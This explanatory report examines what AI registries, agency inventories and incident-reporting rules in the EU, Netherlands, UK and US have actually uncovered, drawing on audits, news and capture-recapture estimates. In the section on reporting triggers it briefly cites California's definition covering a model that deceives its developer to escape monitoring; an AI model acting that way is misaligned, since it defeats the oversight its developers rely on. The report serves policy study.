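# What mandatory AI registries and reporting rules have actually caught

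## What is an AI registry, and what counts as a catch?

An AI registry is a list of AI systems, models or firms, kept by or for a public authority, to which organisations must submit entries. Governments have long kept such lists in other fields, because they can do little about a product without knowing that it exists and who is responsible for it. The European Union makes companies register any chemical they manufacture or import above one tonne a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration registers food facilities, drug makers and medical devices. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national registries of the most capable models, gives company registration as the basic case because it names someone who must accept legal papers on the firm's behalf.

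AI registries began in public administration. New York City started one under a 2019 mayoral order, and China announced a national registry for internet companies' algorithms in 2021. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) counted 83 online lists of algorithms used by public bodies as of late 2024. Of these, 75 were active, including 37 in the United States and 14 in the Netherlands. The count includes lists compiled by universities and campaign groups, to which nobody has to submit anything. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena also concluded that most of the lists report only a handful of systems (Dutch auditors found just 5 per cent of the central government's reported AI systems in the public register) and that researchers had barely studied what the lists contribute.

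### Four duties

Four types of law require organisations to disclose information about their AI. They differ in their trigger, which is the legal condition that makes the duty apply, and in who reads the information.

An inventory is a list that an organisation must compile of the AI systems it uses itself. The requirement is a standing one and isn't triggered by a particular event. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 requires each US federal agency to list its current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. The first readers are the agency's own managers, who may not know what their offices have bought.

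Registration starts when a system goes into use or onto the market. China gives companies covered by its rules ten days from publication to register. Regulators read the entries, and the public can too where the registry is open. Registering means providing information, not, in itself, seeking permission.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before launch, and an official can refuse it. McKernon and colleagues want registries kept separate from this kind of licensing because they think AI safety tests are too immature for anyone to enforce a pass mark with confidence. The two can overlap. In China, for example, filing a generative AI service works in practice much like seeking approval.

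An incident report follows an event, such as a crash or a loss of control. The EU's AI Act calls the event a "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the Act's reporting deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most capable models fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that the authority receiving an incident report may share a summary with other agencies, the industry or the public.

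What counts as a catch depends on the duty being judged. An inventory can reveal a forgotten program but usually does not record when it went wrong. An incident report can record that, and if the authority also has a registry, it can look up which other systems use the same model.

### The path of a filing

A filing is whatever information an organisation submits to a registry or regulator. Take a firm that sells software for judging whether people will repay a loan. EU law treats this use as high-risk, so the firm will have to register the software in an EU database. (The EU has postponed its high-risk rules. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, so what this database will catch lies in the future.)

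Reporting begins with a trigger, the kind of event that must be reported, and legislators can define it badly. The EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened, which leaves out near misses. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must materially raise the risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Such an episode could be reportable in California but not in the EU.

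The next step is self-classification, in which the firm judges whether its own system falls under the duty. The AI Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a high-risk field is too harmless to count as high-risk, for instance because it only prepares work that a human then finishes. The original Act still required the provider to register such a system, which gave regulators an entry they could challenge. The European Commission proposed dropping that requirement. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies advised against the change because it would undermine accountability and public trust. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the law adopted on 29 June 2026 changes the registration duty.

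The firm then has to submit the information. McKernon and colleagues give two reasons it might not want to, which are the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation. The firm may also not know there is anything to report, especially with incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. A provider may never notice harm that is spread thinly over many users. Even an entry submitted on time can omit important information. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena compared public lists with a catalogue of items an entry might disclose and found eleven that no list disclosed, including the quality of the data and whether the system had achieved its objectives.

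Verification means checking a filing against evidence that the filer does not control, not just confirming that every field is filled in. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, distinguishes self-assessment, where the operator computes its own scores, from verification by outside auditors. It shows that verification can be demanding, because auditors would need to see how a developer trained a system to establish that it discriminates through a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. The US programme for dangerous biological agents and toxins similarly inspects laboratories to confirm what they disclose. A registry without the staff or access to do such work holds only what organisations chose to say about themselves.

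In the last step, the authority imposes a consequence, which may be a demand for a correction, a fine or an order to take the system off the market. McKernon and colleagues favour fines set as a share of annual turnover, but their main enforcement tool would be a rule that business customers may use only registered models. Consequences can fail because they are never imposed or because they punish the wrong act. A penalty for failing to report encourages filing, but a penalty for what an honest report contains discourages it, which is why US aviation authorities grant limited immunity to people who report safety problems voluntarily.

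### Catches and their consequences

A catch is a discovery that a filing requirement led to or materially contributed to. A filing may reveal a system that the authority or the public did not know about, or a defect, such as a program that treats one group unfairly or a vehicle that brakes for no reason. A catch may also be the discovery that a required filing is false or missing.

All of these are distinct from any penalty that may follow. Volkswagen installed software in its cars to cheat emissions tests, and US authorities fined it $4.3 billion. The discovery of the software would count as a catch if a filing helped bring it about. The fine is a consequence, and its size reflected the number of cars. A count of fines alone would miss every fault that a firm quietly repaired after a telephone call, and counting only withdrawals would miss nearly all catches.

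A discovery counts as a catch only if the filing contributed to it. Otherwise, registries would get credit for other people's work. Since 2018, Spain's social security administration has used a model to decide which people on sick leave to call in first. Outsiders know about it from a request for information and interviews with people who had access to the algorithm. No registry contributed to that discovery, and if the administration had registered the model afterwards, the entry would only have recorded what had already been found.

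A useful test is whether the discovery would have come at the same time and in the same form without the filing. The test is awkward to apply when a reporter finds a program in a procurement contract and then sees that it is missing from the registry. The reporter did most of the investigating, but the omission is visible only because a registry exists and the law requires the program to be on it. This counts as a catch of a missing filing but not of an unknown system, since the contract had already revealed the program.

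### An invented example

Suppose a country's registration rule covers 100 AI systems, and operators register 40 of them. The regulator checks 10 of those filings and finds 3 faulty. As a result, one operator withdraws its system.

Operators have filed 40 of the 100 systems they should have, so coverage is 40 per cent. The regulator has verified 10 of those filings, and its checks have produced three catches and one withdrawal. Filing a system does not in itself count as a catch, but any entry that revealed a system the regulator did not know about would add to the three.

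If the regulator drew its ten filings at random, the best guess is that 12 of the 40 filings are faulty, including nine that remain undetected. Because the sample is small, the true number of faulty filings could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 (a 95 per cent interval). If the regulator instead picked the ten that looked suspicious, the guess of 12 is probably too high. The checks provide no information about the 60 systems that nobody filed.

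### Estimating what nobody listed

The example began with the figure of 100, which real regulators rarely have but can estimate using a second list. Journalists working without the registry might, for instance, compile a list of 20 systems that fall under the duty, 8 of which also appear among the registry's 40.

| | On the journalists' list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| **On the registry** | 8 | 32 |
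| **Not on the registry** | 12 | unknown |

The registry holds 8 of the journalists' 20 systems, or 40 per cent. If those 20 are a fair sample of all systems, the registry holds 40 per cent of all systems, and the total is 40 × 20 / 8 = 100. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official and church records of deaths, uses the same reasoning to fill the empty cell, multiplying the two counts of entries on only one list and dividing by the count on both. Here that gives 32 × 12 / 8 = 48 systems on neither list. Adding the 52 systems on at least one list again gives a total of 100.

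Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture, and it has revealed undercounts in official statistics before. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared US death records for 2015 with a list of people killed by police that *The Guardian* had built from news reports. To make sure both lists covered the same kind of death, the researchers first removed 60 of the newspaper's 1,146 cases that did not fit the official definition. They found 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only on the official one, and estimated that another 44 were on neither. By that estimate, the government's records had captured 44.9 per cent of the deaths and the newspaper's list 93.1 per cent.

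The method assumes that being on one list does not change a system's odds of being on the other. This is doubtful for AI systems, because a famous system attracts journalists and is also the one its operator would least dare to leave off the registry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the country has 160 systems, 40 well known and 120 obscure. The registry holds 28 of the well-known systems and 12 of the obscure ones, and journalists have found 10 of each. On average, 7 well-known systems and 1 obscure one will then be on both lists. These are the same totals as before, with 40 systems on the registry, 20 on the journalists' list and 8 on both. The formula therefore still estimates 100 systems in all, which puts the registry's coverage at 40 per cent when it is really 25 per cent.

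Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to be reported, and that this kind of dependence makes the estimated total too low and reporting look too complete. Journalists who deliberately look for unregistered systems will have the opposite effect, because their findings will overlap little with the registry and inflate the estimated total.

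The more the lists overlap, the less this matters. When Feldman and colleagues recalculated with the strongest dependence they thought plausible, their total rose only from 1,166 to 1,233, because the newspaper already had nearly every death in the official records. In the invented AI example, the journalists have only a fifth of the registry's entries, so the estimate could be much further off. The problem is worse in a real case, Amsterdam, where Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 4 systems on the city's own register, 41 under the city's name on the national one, and 2 on both. The formula gives 82, but one more match would cut that to 55, and the same city government is responsible for both lists.

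A third list lets researchers examine how the first two depend on each other. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support independent incident databases and use them to cross-check what the industry reports.

### Effects that leave no public trace

A registry can also work without producing a catch that outsiders can count. A ministry that must soon publish how its fraud-scoring program works may drop the program a month before the deadline. The duty to publish has changed what the ministry does, but the registry has no entry for the program and no sign that one is missing. Similarly, a firm that expects an inspection may repair a fault before it files.

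Confidential supervision also hides catches, as when an official reads a filing and calls the company, which then fixes the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps most of its database of nuclear material from the public because thieves and saboteurs could use it. McKernon and colleagues recommend similar secrecy for a registry of AI models, which would hold trade secrets and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The public could look up whether a model is registered and little more, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the registry made ten catches a year or none.

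The lack of a published catch does not prove that a registry has no effect, but it is not evidence of hidden success either. An authority that claims such success can usually publish how many filings it checked and how many faults it found without naming a firm. Deterrence is harder to demonstrate. To measure it, one would compare how many systems of a given kind were in use before and after the duty began, or compare with a similar place without the duty, but the earlier count is often missing because nobody had to keep it. The number of incident reports is a poor substitute because it can rise when systems become more dangerous, when more people use them, or when operators start to obey the law.

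## What have European governments' algorithm registers revealed?

The Dutch government created its national register of algorithms in response to a scandal over childcare benefits. For years the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums, and a risk-scoring program had helped it choose whose applications to check. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, record a motion by Jesse Klaver for a register of algorithms and another by Laurens Dassen for a compulsory one. The register now exists, but it is still not compulsory.

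Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020 where residents could look up some of the algorithms their city used. The Dutch national Algorithm Register followed in December 2022. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the junior minister in charge said that the government had not yet identified all of its own algorithms when the register opened, and that waiting for a complete list would have taken too long.

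### What an entry contains and who has to file one

An entry is a standard form that covers what the algorithm does, whether it is in use and the arguments for and against it. It also lists any impact assessment, which is a study of the risks to privacy or other rights. In one entry in the Algorithm Register, the healthcare inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it choose which newly registered care providers to look at first. The entry lists the tool as "in use", classes it as an "impactful" algorithm and records a data protection assessment.

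Those classes determine how urgently a ministry has to publish its algorithms. Category A, which comes first, covers high-risk AI systems as defined by the EU's AI Act. Category B covers impactful algorithms, such as the inspectorate's. A June 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer about the finance ministry's algorithms adds a category for algorithms that an organisation publishes for other reasons, and a category D for algorithms exempt from publication.

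No Dutch law requires any of these entries. In 2022 the government promised the Tweede Kamer a statutory duty covering at least high-risk algorithms. In December 2023 every ministry promised to have the register fully up to date in 2025, according to Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024). The departments later narrowed that commitment, agreeing to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 and any new ones immediately, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). In September 2025 the junior minister told parliament that the time was not right for a statutory duty (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Registration therefore depends on ministers' promises to parliament, and an agency that breaks them faces awkward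 questions but no fine. The EU's database of high-risk systems will make registration a legal duty for some of those systems.

Each organisation writes its own entries and is responsible for them. In the same letter, the junior minister wrote that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision, and described a system the government had yet to build. Independent IT auditors would judge each organisation against an agreed set of norms, and elected councils would hold its leaders to account for the auditors' findings. The data protection authority, which has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, would provide a further level of supervision above them.

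### What the Court of Audit found by asking

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government and can legally demand information, produced the best estimate of what the register was missing. For a study published in 2024, it asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems, excluding military and national security systems. It also interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth.

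The organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 were no longer in use. Another 120 were in regular use, according to *Netherlands*, a survey of the Dutch law on automated decisions (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026). The police had the most in use, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency UWV with 10. About two thirds of the systems were mainly for internal work, such as turning speech into text or removing names from documents.

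Only 5 per cent of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the Algorithm Register, but agencies didn't have to register every system. The 433 include experiments and abandoned projects, and much of the rest is office software that doesn't affect the public. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in regular use, the register held 18 per cent of the AI in use, and a larger share of the AI that affects citizens. Calculating a compliance rate would require a count of the systems that agencies should have registered, which the Court did not publish and the agencies may not have had.

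The organisations also told the Court that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Verboeket and van den Brink report from the same study that a third of the systems the organisations themselves called high-risk had no impact assessment. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems met expectations, in some cases because they had not set a goal beforehand.

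The organisations classified their own systems and labelled most of them "minimal risk". Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, pointed out that they have an incentive to do so, because minimal-risk systems are exempt from most of the requirements. The Court's slides, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), quote one organisation that had provisionally classed its simple AI as "minimal" and its advanced image and text processing as "limited". It expected to reclassify some systems after assessing them properly. That sounds more like haste than evasion, but a system with too low a label is still left out of the group that ministers promised to register first.

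All of these findings rely on what the organisations told the Court, so 433 is probably too low, since an agency could not report a system it had forgotten. Even so, agencies had voluntarily published only about one in twenty of the systems they disclosed when a body with audit powers asked.

### What the Court found by looking

Two years earlier, for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court picked nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, and examined them against a framework of basic requirements it had developed the year before. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

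The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm developed by an outside supplier to judge the quality of passport photographs. The office could not verify for itself that the judgements were correct, which could lead to discrimination. The police used a program called the Criminality Anticipation System to forecast where and when crime was likely, and did not check it for bias. The migration directorate had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. Three other bodies, including the agency that awards housing benefits, had weak IT controls. Six of the nine organisations in the sample did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

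The Court deliberately chose algorithms with a large impact and a high risk, so six out of nine is not a failure rate for the whole government. The sample does show that a register entry would miss faults the office itself doesn't know about. If an office cannot tell whether its photo checker works, it cannot report a problem with it, even if it fills in the form honestly. The register played no part in these findings, because it opened seven months after the Court published its audit in May 2022.

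### A larger register and a new audit

The register has grown quickly since its launch. It went from 109 entries then to 291 in mid-February 2024, according to *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), an article on the local government news site Gemeente.nu. By January 2025 it had 675. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026.

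By then 513 organisations had joined, but some, including Maastricht and Dordrecht, had published nothing. Amsterdam had published 69 entries, up from the 41 that Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found under its name in 2024, and Utrecht had 45. Gouda had not joined at all, and it is hard to believe that a city of its size uses no algorithm worth registering. We also can't tell much about coverage from the register's growth, because nobody knows how many algorithms are in use. The register's 1,450 entries can't be compared with the Court's 433 systems, because they include plain decision rules as well as AI.

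The government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, finally examined the entries themselves in 2026. At the interior ministry's request, they tested the quality and completeness of 37 entries from ten central government organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results, which the government published on 23 October. Organisations had nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but the substantive fields mostly did not follow the register's own standard. The "considerations" field, which should give the arguments for and against an algorithm, listed almost only advantages. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries.

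A reader of the register cannot tell whether an empty field means the organisation never assessed the algorithm or assessed it without saying so. The first would point to a gap in how the government controls its software, and the second would be a clerical lapse.

These catches are modest. The reported findings concern missing or one-sided information, and none involves an algorithm that worked differently from its description. The auditors studied only central government bodies, but municipalities have filed most of the entries.

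Their most useful finding was about algorithms missing from the register. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they buy from suppliers, and two called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm.

### The British standard

The United Kingdom published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary template. Public bodies that completed it could have their records posted on the government's website. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. Ten months later, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out detailed rules on who must file and what they may withhold.

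The voluntary phase had produced few records. In May 2025 a government blog post, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, counted 59 records, of which 53 had appeared in the previous twelve months and only six in the first two and a half years. Announcing a duty to publish did not change this by itself. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the standard at the Government Digital Service, told the Open Government Partnership that ministers had backed it, but that agreement in a meeting does not make teams send in their records. The service had to draw up a plan for approaching the departments.

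That effort seems to have worked. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that there were 125 records by April 2026. It also says the government met its own target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March 2025.

That coverage is complete only against a list the departments drew up themselves, so a tool that a department had overlooked or judged out of scope did not count as missing. The target also left out the public bodies attached to departments, which run many services. Beyond central government, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages organisations to file. It allows them to withhold information that could endanger health and safety, hamper law enforcement, hurt someone's commercial interests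 or help people to game a process. The British result is better than the Dutch one in that departments set a date and kept to it. The number of tools they missed is unknown, because no auditor has done for Britain what the Court of Audit did in the Netherlands.

In March 2026 the UK Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reported an analysis of how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. Those are reasonable aims for a transparency scheme, but they are different from catching problems, because a record could achieve both while describing a faulty tool.

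Scotland has its own register, which covers systems at an earlier stage. The Scottish Government's *Record your AI system* requires public servants to record systems they are considering or testing, as well as those in live use. It also tells them to search the register for similar systems before they develop a new one. The register can therefore help officials avoid duplicating work, even if no citizen reads it.

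### Who made the discoveries

The known faults in Dutch government algorithms came to light through means other than the register. Auditors found the weaknesses in the passport and policing programs, and judges had forced agencies to disclose how their software worked before the register existed. The country's highest administrative court ruled in 2017 and 2018 on AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution for environmental permits. It held that an authority must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such decisions fully, promptly and on its own initiative. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a system that combined government databases to flag possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. As Verboeket and van den Brink explain, anyone affected by a decision can also demand the underlying data to support an appeal. A register entry does not give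 them that right, and it describes the algorithm in general rather than how it treated a particular person.

In November 2026, the data protection authority reported that the Tax Administration had failed ten of the twelve checks in an inspection (Dagblad010, *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond*, 2026). The Tax Administration was doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria and could not show that humans played a meaningful part in decisions. It had already published 35 entries in the register by mid-2025.

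Five months before that inspection report, the interior ministry described research into agencies' use of risk selection, in which software picks out files for staff to examine. The agencies had told the researchers that a person always handled the file before any decision. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the ministry accepted this account but warned that the study was too limited to generalise from. The research and the inspection may not have covered the same tools, but the agencies were describing their own practice, whereas the authority was asking for proof.

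The most telling case concerns the benefits agency, which was part of the Tax Administration during the childcare scandal. Since 2022 it has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help early. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious flaws. Colleagues who investigate abuse could also read the advisers' notes on their conversations with parents, so a parent who accepted help might be giving evidence to the fraud department. On 5 December 2026 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

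The Court found the defect without the help of a register entry, so the register did not contribute to that finding. The newspaper's discovery only just counts as catching a missing filing, because the finance ministry had told parliament that the agency would register its algorithms during 2026, and the agency still had 26 days left when the story appeared. The register did not lead to a correction, and the algorithm was still running 19 months after the Court's report.

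No case has surfaced in which someone read a Dutch or British register entry, saw that the algorithm was faulty and got it changed. The Court's audits, the ministry's letters of September 2025 and June 2026 and the OECD article describe none. The article supports its case for transparency with failures such as the British exam-grading algorithm of 2020 and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which raised false debts against benefit claimants, but the public learned of both without a register. There may have been unpublicized corrections, but in its June 2026 letter the ministry describes authorities stepping in after signals or complaints about discrimination, and does not mention register entries as a source of such cases.

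### Do registers show only harmless systems?

Critics say public registers show harmless systems and omit troubling ones, which makes a government look more open than it is. Dutch policy gives them some support. Under a late 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, an agency may withhold a risk-selection algorithm, or publish it without its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The agency must be able to justify the exemption. The concern about fraudsters gaming the system is legitimate, but the exemption covers the kind of program that went wrong in the childcare scandal and led parliament to ask for a register.

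Agencies do publish some consequential algorithms. The customs service has published all 48 of the impactful algorithms it identified, and the labour inspectorate has published a risk-selection tool. A register of government AI can also be expected to look rather dull, because two thirds of the systems in the Court's study mainly served internal work.

Defenders of registers argue instead that the main benefit comes before publication, because an agency first has to find out what it runs. Under the 2025 agreement between the departments, an organisation lists all its algorithms, decides which ones belong in the register, and then writes the entries. The Tax Administration's search found 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk AI. When the education ministry reported to the Tweede Kamer in 2025, it named five algorithms and warned that the number might change because some of its services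 had not finished looking. This suggests that the ministry had no complete list before the search.

This is probably the strongest case for the registers so far. The benefit comes from the inventory, which an agency could compile without publishing anything, but the public deadline makes someone do the work. The evidence does not yet include an agency that fixed or abandoned an algorithm because its search had found it. Some of the Tax Administration's 84 algorithms will never appear in the register because they will not go into operation, but the agency has not linked that to the search.

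The search can also miss tools for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In the 2026 study of risk selection, the researchers suspected that agencies do not recognise all of their own risk-selection tools, because the line between sorting files and profiling people is hard to draw in practice. The person compiling the list may also never hear about software that the agency buys. This is a particular problem for municipalities, which often lack the expertise to build their own software. In 2024 research cited by Verboeket and van den Brink, half of the AI applications that municipalities used were anonymisation tools or software from an outside company.

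## What have government AI inventories in the United States and Canada revealed?

In 2020, Executive Order 13960 required US federal agencies to search for their algorithms, and Congress wrote that duty into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Dutch agencies, by contrast, do this search because ministers promised to publish the algorithms.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the reporting rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list their "use cases", the particular tasks for which they use AI. They must include tools that are in development, on trial, in use or recently retired, whether they built or bought them, and should include a tool when in doubt. For routine office tasks, such as transcribing meetings, they only confirm that someone in the agency uses AI for them. The Defense Department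 and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so.

Agencies send OMB an inventory and then publish a version without the entries that the law lets them withhold. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. Even so, the public version can be much shorter than the internal one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

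### Missing and inaccurate entries

In 2023 FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that researchers at Stanford Law School and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had both raised concerns that many agencies were complying late. FedScoop also reviewed the inventories of more than 20 of the largest agencies. Some were detailed, others contained little information, and a few seemed to omit AI uses that the agency had disclosed elsewhere.

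It is hard to say how many inventories were missing, because the order applied to "agencies" without naming them. An official directory of the executive branch listed 278 agencies in 2022, or about 220 without the military, intelligence and independent regulatory bodies that the order exempts. An agency without a published inventory had not necessarily broken the rules, since some of the 220 are bureaus whose parent department may report for them, and others may have had no AI.

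GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the official instructions and drew on interviews with officials. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation, and three said they had none. Five of the twenty inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that did not say whether a system was planned or already running. Two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

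GAO found these faults in the filings and told all 15 agencies to correct them. But comparing entries with a template reveals empty fields much more easily than unlisted systems, and it does not test whether the listed systems work.

### Which systems count as high-impact

Since 2024, an inventory entry can bring requirements for the system it describes. In March of that year, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* introduced minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced those two categories with one, "high-impact" AI, but kept many of the practices. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm, train its operators and let people appeal its results.

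The new category is also defined more narrowly. The earlier one covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas high-impact AI has to be "the principal basis" for one. Software that ranks tips for an investigator to read clearly influences an investigation, but an agency can argue that the investigator's judgement is the principal basis for what follows.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) measured the effect by matching more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Most of the matched systems with a risk label in 2024 kept it (175), while 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of the downgraded systems help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a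 decision. Eight systems gained a label. These counts cover only the systems that Brookings could match, about half of the 2024 inventory.

Agencies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-impact. The 2025 inventory has 110 entries that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of a decision at all. In August 2026, the federal personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more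 AI use* (2026).

### What the newest totals show

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 AI uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings puts the increase from 2024 at 69 per cent. Government Executive puts it at 105 per cent because it starts from an early total for 2024 of 1,757, which later grew. Government Executive counts 56 participating agencies, while Brookings counts 41.

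Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed how it used AI. It had started to list research and development projects that it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Any of those that were old systems reported for the first time would be catches, the most useful thing an inventory could reveal, but the published totals do not separate them from new systems.

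Agencies labelled 445 of the AI uses in the 2025 inventory (12.3 per cent) as high-impact. In 2024 they had labelled 351 (16.5 per cent) as affecting rights or safety. MeriTalk reported that the 2024 inventory listed 227 of these systems when it first came out, and that 206 of them had received extensions of up to a year to meet the minimum practices. Agencies most often wanted more time to complete independent evaluations, reduce new risks and carry out impact assessments. Brookings found that the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required details about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use.

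An empty field is as ambiguous here as in the Dutch register, but the filing requirement still revealed the gaps. Outsiders could count them only because OMB had specified what each entry must contain.

### Did agencies stop using anything?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact systems into line or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their updated inventories with the earlier ones. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the best evidence that the exercise changed anything:

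| Agency | Change around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Moved four high-impact systems out of use, either back to development or into retirement |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements |
| Energy | Relabelled two systems, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
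| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact |

The four systems that Veterans Affairs took out of use are the clearest case. Taking them out of use exempted them from the requirements, so the department may have found a fault in them or may just not have finished the paperwork. It also filled in the safeguard fields for the 90 high-impact systems it kept in use, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Labor Department did not name the systems it had stopped. The State Department's spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing, although its own inventory showed a high-impact pilot as retired.

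The deadline probably caused most of these changes, but without the inventory a reader could not have seen them, including the Energy Department's escape from the requirements for two systems by relabelling them. The new labels may well have been right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone.

Agencies can also waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it describes is for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department does not class as high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security agents use a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identity.

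### The agency that published nothing

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026. It had been using AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, and in 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses, according to FedScoop. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials could not determine why the agency had not disclosed these uses earlier, which they blamed on staff turnover and a lack of records.

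The first inventory was also incomplete. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that the inventory omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The watchdog considered the program high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the software might flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A high-impact label would have required the minimum practices, but the pilot belonged in the inventory either way, because OMB's instructions cover pilots.

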